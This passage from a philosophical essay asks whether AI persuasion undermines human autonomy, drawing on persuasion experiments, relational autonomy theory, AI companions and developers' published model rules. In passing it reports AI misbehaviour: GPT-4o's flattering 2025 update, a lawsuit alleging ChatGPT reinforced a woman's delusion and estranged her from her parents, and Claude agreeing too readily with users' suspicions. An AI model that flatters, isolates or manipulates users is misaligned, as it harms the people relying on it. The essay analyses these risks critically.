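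Each participant got one of four assistants: a warm one that used praise and emojis, one that explained things in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, one that did both, or a plain one. The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, while the two together made it about as persuasive as the plain one. Knowing about the listener had helped a little in the political experiments, but it did not help here.

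The differences between the assistants had no detectable effect on decisions. Whichever assistant they had, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget now rejected it, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it now approved it. People who thought the assistant more competent were more likely to follow it. People who said they knew more about AI thought the assistant less competent but were also more likely to follow it, so familiarity with AI may not protect people from relying on it.

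The experiment by Yazan and colleagues doesn't establish their suggestion that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert. The assistant spoke last, the experts had no chance to reply, and no comparison group heard the same arguments from a person or merely had time to reconsider. The choice was also imaginary and had no correct answer, and someone who changes her mind after hearing a new argument may be using good judgement. The results do show that one short conversation can reverse a person's decision when she has no settled view. Mara has thought about her job for years, so she would probably be harder to persuade, but people often consult chatbots about unfamiliar choices.

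The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "influence and manipulation" among the risks from malicious use, but puts risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks, next to effects on jobs. This classification fits the evidence from Claude's users, because a person can lose some control over her life without anyone intending to take it. Independent experts wrote the report, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations. Its summary says that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at persuading people in experiments, and Hackenburg's later results against debaters and canvassers go further.

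### Is superhuman persuasion possible?

Whether AI is already a superhuman persuader depends on what "superhuman" means. If it means more persuasive than the best available humans, AI already is in text conversations with strangers about policy and small donations. Salespeople, politicians or trusted friends might do better than the people who took part in the experiments, and human persuaders might also do better face to face. But the abstention claim requires a persuader who could get nearly anyone to choose nearly anything, and no experiment has shown an ability close to that.

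Sceptics think AI will never become a far superior persuader, because there is a low limit to how far words can persuade people. Some psychologists believe no speaker, however skilled, could exceed it. Persuasion also requires attention. Participants in the experiments were paid to discuss politics for about ten minutes, which few people would volunteer to do at home. Many would never reply to the persuader at all.

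The trend with model size also supports the sceptics. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, moving people 40 points instead of 10 would take about 19 tenfold increases, which is not feasible. The most persuasive model in those experiments had an effect of nearly 12 points, and the newer models of 2026 reached about 13, though on different issues.

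The extrapolation depends on models continuing to become more persuasive through size alone. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the first stage, so a new training method could matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power. The experiments ended in May 2026 and tested only models available by then. A persuader that could act over months, or control what else a person reads, would also have means of influence that none of these studies allowed. The evidence supports the sceptics about single conversations with present systems, but it can't establish a limit on how persuasive future systems could be.

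Another reply is that control could build up over many conversations. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, as the average one did after ten months, and these shifts added up in full, twenty conversations would move a person 38 points. But the second conversation might just repeat the first, renewing its effect without adding to it. Even that would matter to someone who talked to the same AI every week, because the effect would never have time to fade. Nobody has tested which happens, and Hackenburg and colleagues name it as a question for future work. Sharma and colleagues expect repeated disempowerment to compound because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in circumstances that reflect them. For example, if Mara left her job because of one bad conversation, she would have to make her next decision without a salary.

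Small shifts can also add up across people. If an AI moved a million voters by two points and this carried over to their votes, it could decide a close referendum, although each vote would still depend mostly on the person casting it. Clark concludes from the 2026 results that "those who control AI can change society". He could be right even if premise 2 were true of nobody. His worry is about power, and it would justify limits on the companies and governments that control persuasive AI even if every listener kept her autonomy.

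### A trial that would measure capacities

None of these studies tested whether people could answer for their new opinions, whether they trusted their own judgement as much as they should, or whether they could manage without the AI later. Participants only rated policies, gave away pennies or approved a budget. Two people whose ratings both moved from 40 to 53 count the same, even if one could defend her new view against a new objection and the other could only say that the AI had been convincing.

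A better trial would recruit people who, like Mara, were already thinking about leaving a job, and follow them for about a year. For the first six months, the researchers would randomly give them one of the following:

- an assistant that argues for leaving or for staying
- an assistant that asks questions and raises objections, but recommends nothing
- the same facts in writing, with nobody to talk to
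- no help.

The written facts are meant to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the conversation. The researchers would then take the assistants away, wait a month and test what people could do without them.

Researchers could test independence by giving each person an unfamiliar decision and a persuasive brief with several errors and one important omission, then counting how many of these flaws she found. They could test self-trust by asking her to make forecasts and say how confident she was in each. McLeod's account requires self-trust to be justified, so the aim would be for her confidence to match her accuracy.

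Answerability is the hardest to test, because a superior persuader might have given the person a reply to every likely objection. But the researchers would have the transcripts, so an interviewer could raise a strong objection and a weak one that never came up in the person's conversations with the assistant. Someone who answers for her own decision should be more troubled by the strong objection, while someone who is only repeating the assistant's case would probably dismiss both or say that the assistant must have thought of them.

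Such a trial would be slow, and companies might replace the models before it ended. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues call this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

The results could still change the argument about abstention. If people with the arguing assistant did worse on the tests than people with no help, while those with the questioning assistant did better, there would be equally good reasons to stop AI from pushing people towards a conclusion and to avoid silencing it. If both groups did worse, the problem would be depending on an assistant at all, and telling it not to persuade would do little to help. If the arguing assistant changed many people's decisions but left their scores as high as everyone else's, defenders of premise 2 would have to explain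 why people who could still judge so well had not made those decisions themselves.

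## Can an AI be part of the relationships that support autonomy?

Relational theorists approve of some relationships because those relationships help people govern themselves. If an AI can take part in such a relationship, respect for Mara's autonomy gives it a reason to speak, and it might fail her by staying silent. If it can't, relational theory may give grounds for rejecting the abstention claim when it is applied to parents, friends and teachers, but not when it is applied to a machine.

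### A chatbot in a conservative community

Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, argue that machines can be among the relations that support a person's autonomy, especially when that person's human relations are oppressive. They imagine a young pregnant woman in a highly conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion because she isn't financially or emotionally able to look after a baby. She can't discuss this with her family or most of her friends, many of whom are devoted mothers, because she fears their disdain. A chatbot helps her think about what she wants, plan her finances and find out about clinics and safety.

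Kempt and colleagues think the chatbot gives her, as well as facts, a moment of reflection in which she can tell her own deeply held preferences from the expectations of people around her. A chatbot that kept silent out of respect for her autonomy would leave her with only her community's opinion.

The example is persuasive partly because the chatbot has no aim of its own. If its owner shared the community's views, the chatbot could put the same pressure on her as her relatives do, at any hour. Kempt and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms can be biased but take what they call an "optimistic stance" that human design and oversight can correct the bias. The example should also work in reverse, if her friends took it for granted that she would end the pregnancy and she was inclined to keep the baby. A chatbot that supported her autonomy, and not just one view of abortion, would help her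 just as well.

### Filling in someone's decision matrix

Kempt and colleagues use decision theory to say when a machine's help is legitimate. In their example, someone is choosing health insurance for the next ten years. A decision matrix lists her options, the states of the world that might affect the outcome, how likely she thinks each state is, and how much she values each outcome. The last column shows the total for each option after each value is multiplied by its probability.

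| | Health problems (20%) | No health problems (80%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |

On these figures she should go without insurance. But people tend to misjudge small risks and give too little weight to the future, so her figures may not reflect what she really believes and wants. Doctors, friends or a machine that displays risks clearly could help her correct them. Kempt and colleagues hold that a machine supports her autonomy if it helps her build the matrix and fill it in, but not if it removes options she already had or changes the payoffs directly through rewards and penalties.

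A persuader can greatly influence her choice without crossing that boundary. If it convinced her that her chance of health problems was 60%, premium insurance would score highest at 4.8, against 4.4 for basic insurance and 4.0 for none. Or it could leave the probabilities unchanged and describe uninsured illness so vividly that she valued it at −20 instead of 0. Going without insurance would then score 4.0, and basic insurance would score highest. Either way, she keeps all three options, and nobody has offered her a reward.

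Kempt and colleagues also require the finished matrix to be a more authentic and well-reasoned representation of her underlying values and beliefs. This works fairly well for probabilities. If the medical evidence supports a risk of 60%, the persuader has corrected a mistake, and if it supports 20%, the persuader has misled her. The requirement is harder to apply to values. The −20 might reflect a fear she had avoided, or one the persuader gave her. Kempt and colleagues themselves hold that people form their values through relationships, so there may be no finished set of underlying values for the matrix to match.

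Their boundary therefore needs the check that separated Persuader B from Persuader C: whether the persuader would have described uninsured illness just as vividly if its maker earned more from people who went uninsured. The matrix can't be used for this check, because it shows what someone believes and wants but not how she came to believe and want it.

### What a machine cannot supply

Kempt and colleagues do not think machines can replace the people in someone's life. They say a chatbot matches what a user writes with patterns in its training data rather than appreciating her personality. The personal touches, such as her name and interests, usually come from her. The chatbot has no interests of its own and no genuine agency, so nobody can blame it for its mistakes, and it lacks the trustworthiness of a friend. They conclude that people should not automate their relationships, even though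 automating other things can support their autonomy.

How much these reservations matter depends on the relational theory. On a causally relational account, if a chatbot's questions improve the skills Meyers describes, it makes little difference whether anyone can blame the chatbot. Some constitutive accounts require more than better skills. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue that other people's respect is itself part of a person's autonomy, and that AI systems cannot literally respect anyone because they are not moral agents, at least at present. On this view, the chatbot could help the pregnant woman think and tell her where to find people who would give her the recognition that her family withholds, but it could not give her that recognition itself.

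Laitinen and Sahlgren add that AI systems fall under "ought-to-be norms", which are standards for how something should be. The corresponding duties belong to responsible people, such as designers and users. If that is right, premise 3 cannot give the AI itself a duty to keep quiet. The people who make Mara's persuader owe her respect, and they are accountable for what it withholds from her as well as what it says.

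Ubuntu, an African tradition of thought in which people become fully human through their relationships with others, leads to a similar worry. *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (2023) argues that treating humanoid robots as human is morally concerning if the robots crowd out human relations, because people cannot experience equality, solidarity and reciprocity with a robot. This is an objection to replacing people, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that helps a lonely woman find a support group.

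Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, also draw on Ubuntu and relational theories from moral philosophy. They argue that the principle of autonomy in popular AI ethics frameworks does not cover many of the ways AI can violate people's autonomy, or the harms tied to the legacy of colonisation, which particularly affect already marginalised people. Their criticism suggests that looking at one user and one machine is not enough. Suppose a chatbot learned what a sensible career is mainly from texts written in rich countries, and advised a young woman in a farming village to move to the city. It might give her good reasons and leave the choice to her. But if it gave everyone her age in the district the same advice, it would help determine whether the village survived, even though nobody there had any say in the chatbot's design.

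### Companions, desires and self-image

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, start from the relational view that a person is always becoming who she is through her dealings with the world. They worry that AI will "intercept" this process by anticipating what people want before they have worked it out. An AI assistant that can read someone's messages and calendar may suggest a reply or a restaurant before she has thought about either. A human assistant might do the same, but he has his own life and point of view, whereas the AI operates only within hers.

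They describe two ways this could go wrong. An assistant might keep serving a person's existing preferences until she found it hard to notice that she wanted something different. Or an assistant built to hold her attention might experiment to find out what it can get her to want. They also ask whether someone can fully own an action that an assistant planned or carried out for her, and whether she will accept responsibility if it turns out badly.

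An assistant that exploits changing preferences is much like the persuaders that change people's values. More surprisingly, an assistant that serves existing preferences, as Persuader B does, could also do harm. Suppose Mara values security at thirty, and B chooses her holidays, news and job alerts accordingly. By forty, she may never have come across anything that would show her whether she still values it. A friend with tastes of his own would sometimes have dragged her to things she expected to hate. B supports her autonomy over the years only if it also shows her things it predicts she won't choose. Schiller and colleagues present both dangers as possibilities and call for empirical research on them.

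*How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, Leuenberger's summary of her article *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), is about self-image. People come to think they are funny when others laugh at their jokes, and an AI companion, a chatbot that offers friendship or romance, can influence them in the same way. Leuenberger thinks a companion can do its users good. The conversation is always about them, so it can prompt self-reflection, as a diary might. They can describe a traumatic experience without upsetting the listener, or try out a version of themselves that they would be embarrassed to show another person.

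But an AI companion tends not to respond to cruelty with anger or resistance, so a cruel user may come to think that his behaviour is tolerable. The companion also knows only what he tells it. A friend who saw him shout at a waiter could dispute his account of the evening, while a companion is more likely to accept it.

So a chatbot that doesn't judge its user helps the pregnant woman but could make a bully worse. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is. That would help someone who knows she needs more disagreement, but a person who is deceiving himself probably wouldn't change the setting.

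It can also be hard to tell support from isolation. *Fatal deception* argues that chatbots threaten relational autonomy when an effortless simulation of connection displaces the demanding work of human relationships. It describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT impersonated "divine entities" to a 32-year-old woman and told her that her parents "played roles in a story too small for your soul". If the allegation is true, the chatbot distanced her from her family, as the pregnant woman's chatbot did, but the distance allegedly reinforced a delusion, whereas it helped the pregnant woman see her situation more clearly.

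The user's own approval doesn't show which is happening. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, point out that someone under coercion may state her decision firmly, and that someone whose judgement a chatbot has gradually replaced may be entirely satisfied. They would look at how a person reached the decision, including whether she had real alternatives and could have disagreed. But they oppose removing empathy from all AI systems, partly because users whom one platform turns away may go to a less regulated one. Similarly, if a scrupulous company accepted the abstention claim and its AI refused to discuss Mara's career, she might ask a less scrupulous company's AI.

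### Challenging the AI

Whether a relationship with an AI supports someone's autonomy seems to depend on four conditions. She must be able to challenge the AI and change its mind, she must be able to leave, and she must still hear other views. Whoever controls the AI must also not be free to use it against her.

Current chatbots change their answers easily, often too easily. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT praise users uncritically and validate harmful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. An AI that gives in to every objection is no better a critic than one that never gives in. Mara needs an adviser that changes its recommendation when she mentions that her employer has offered her a year's unpaid leave, but not just because she sounds annoyed.

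If Mara convinces a friend that people in her field recover quickly from a failed venture, he may tell the next person who asks him. If she gives a chatbot good reasons to change its mind, she can correct the advice she gets, but it will normally give other users the same advice as before unless the company retrains it. Her limited influence makes the relationship less equal than friendship, though no less equal than her relationship with the writer of a careers handbook.

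### Leaving

Mara can close the app whenever she likes, but leaving becomes harder as the AI gathers information about her. After three years it may have details of her finances, her worries and every job she has considered, all of which a new assistant would lack. A company could make leaving easier by letting her take her records with her.

Attachment is another problem. Xu and colleagues say that users typically don't notice themselves becoming dependent, because things seem to be going well. They want the system to look for signs of dependence, such as distress when it is unavailable, and to respond gently and early. But they also want its assessments of users to expire instead of becoming permanent labels. These aims are hard to reconcile because, they say, dependence shows only across many conversations. To notice it, a system would have to remember enough about a user to hold the kind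 of knowledge that makes a persuader powerful.

Leuenberger notes that the provider of an AI companion can change it, restrict it or shut it down at any time, and that neither the companion nor the provider shares the user's attachment. A friend may also grow distant, but in a healthy friendship he would lose something too.

### One adviser for millions

Suppose every adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong about a career decision. If 1,000 people each ask a different friend, and the friends' mistakes are unrelated, about 100 people will get bad advice. If they all ask the same model and get the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all of them will get bad advice and a 90% chance that none will. The expected number is 100 either way, but people misled by their friends can learn from the roughly 900 who got good advice. If the model is wrong, nobody in the group has good advice to share.

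A single model also makes second opinions less useful. If Mara asked three friends a yes-or-no question and followed the majority, she would go wrong about 3% of the time. If she asked the same model three times, or asked three apps that run on it, she would still go wrong 10% of the time.

Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that societies learn when many people try different things and respond to what happens, as scientists and buyers in a market do. If an AI filters everyone's choices through one picture of how the world works, people will seldom try what that picture rules out, so they won't find out if it is wrong. Using the same criteria for everyone also attracts people who want to exploit those criteria. Agencies already sell services that make a business more likely to appear in ChatGPT's answers, whereas to influence a million separate friends they would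 have to win over each one.

He adds that personalised influence is hard to hold to account. People can argue about whether a warning label on sugary drinks is fair because they all see the same label. They have no shared experience to discuss if an AI steers each of them differently. One model advising millions could push them all towards the same end while telling each person something different, and they might never find out.

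Separate friends do not always give independent advice, though. Most of the pregnant woman's many friends would tell her the same thing, and the chatbot gives her a different view. The number of advisers matters less than whether any of them would notice what the rest have missed. But if everyone in a society consults the same model, it could narrow the range of opinion there even as it widens one woman's choices.

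### Who controls the AI

*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) argues that AI companionship involves three parties, although philosophers have treated it as a relationship between two. The third party is the provider, which determines how the companion responds, can alter it without its consent or resistance, and can end its existence. Parents, employers and therapists may have some influence over how a human friend behaves, but no outsider has all of these powers over him.

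In February 2023, for example, the company behind Replika removed sexually explicit role-play from its companion app. Users returned to companions they had known for months or years and described them as "cold" or "a different person". A person can confront a friend who becomes cold, and the friend has to answer for it, but a Replika user could confront only the companion, which had not made the decision. Lange concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to design an AI that encourages the expectations of a personal relationship while the provider can rewrite it from outside. Lange proposes principles such as "continuity assurance" as partial substitutes for the protections of a relationship between two people.

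The argument is about companions, so it mostly doesn't apply to an adviser that never encourages friendship. One of its conditions is also stronger than it needs to be. Lange says that each party's contributions must originate within the relationship and not in an outsider's specifications. He allows that upbringing and culture shape a friend's character, as a relational theorist would insist, but says that the resulting character is the friend's own and persists under pressure. The important difference is that the provider's control never ends. A company can remake Mara's adviser the night before she has to decide, whereas the parents who helped form a friend can no longer remake him.

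That is the republican complaint about unchecked power. It applies even when an AI meets the other three conditions, because whoever controls the AI can usually stop it from meeting them.

### Asking questions instead of steering

Koralus proposes an AI that questions people instead of steering them. He thinks modern life presents people with more choices than they can handle, so without AI they may become ineffective. But if an AI frames their choices for them, they could end up living by what he calls "autocomplete for life". His solution, which comes from Socrates, relies on the idea that when a question changes someone's mind, the change can still be her own, wherever the question came from.

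Suppose a man believes that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks him about a person who looks at a stopped watch at noon and, not realising it has stopped, believes that it is noon. The belief is true, and trusting a watch is normally reasonable, but most people would deny that this is knowledge. If the man changes his mind, he does so by his own standards. Koralus's standard is that a person's judgement should survive any question they might consider from an appropriate range. They don't have to consider every question, which would paralyse them, but they must respond to those that come up.

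His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced a subject's central questions but doesn't try to win her over. The student may never discover what the tutor thinks, and both can do well even if they disagree. An AI like this would fit well with Westlund's account of answerability, because Mara would have to find her own replies.

But choosing questions can steer people as effectively as choosing facts. A persuader that wants Mara to stay can ask how she would pay the rent, and one that wants her to leave can ask how she will feel at sixty. Koralus recognises that a manipulator can imitate a philosopher. He therefore requires that the AI itself seek the truth, and that it take its questions from communities of truth-seekers who have learned what is worth asking. The user chooses which communities to join. This protects her from a central authority but not from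 her own blind spots, since someone like Hill's Deferential Wife might choose a community that never questions deference.

Questions aren't always more respectful than statements. If the AI knows that Mara's prospective employer is nearly bankrupt, it should tell her rather than ask whether she has considered the firm's finances.

Koralus does more than most to address control. He wants users to own their AI systems, with privacy strict enough to protect freedom of thought and safeguards against changes they have not authorised. The systems would learn from users and from one another, and people could choose between competing systems and swap parts of them. In principle, this meets all four conditions, but he admits that it would be very difficult to build. The AI must also be independent enough to question its owner, yet an owner who controls its settings could stop it from doing so.

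### Developers' rules on influence

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave, and neither document rules out persuasion. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. It treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, as a warning sign of manipulation. This test is close to asking whether Mara would object if she read the full record of the persuader's planning. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should not steer users to serve the models' own agenda. Both documents oppose misleading people through selective emphasis, which is how Mara's persuader gets most of its power.

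Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in programming. If a user depends on Claude for emotional support, the constitution says Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the user having other sources of support. The constitution also tells Claude to encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that its influence could affect a whole society. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that tells models to support users' ties with other people and discourages behaviour that could isolate users.

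These rules partly meet the conditions about challenge and other voices. The Model Spec tells models not to flatter users, and the constitution asks Claude to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome. But a rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. The Model Spec already warned against flattery when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the study of Claude's conversations found the model agreeing too readily with users' suspicions. Neither document can ensure that people have an independent adviser to turn to, however carefully each model encourages them to seek advice elsewhere.

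The condition about leaving is largely unmet. Both companies discourage their models from fostering unhealthy dependence, but the documents do not give users a right to take what an assistant has learned about them to a competitor, or to keep using a version they have come to rely on.

Control is the largest gap. The constitution places some limits on it. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against their users' basic interests, and Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Anthropic also says it has internal safeguards against misusing its own control over training and hopes to make them easier for outsiders to trust. But each company writes its own document, trains its own models and can revise both. Mara has no part in that process and cannot check the result. Meeting the condition would require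 someone outside the company with the power to inspect the model that advises her and to stop the company from changing it in ways that work against her.
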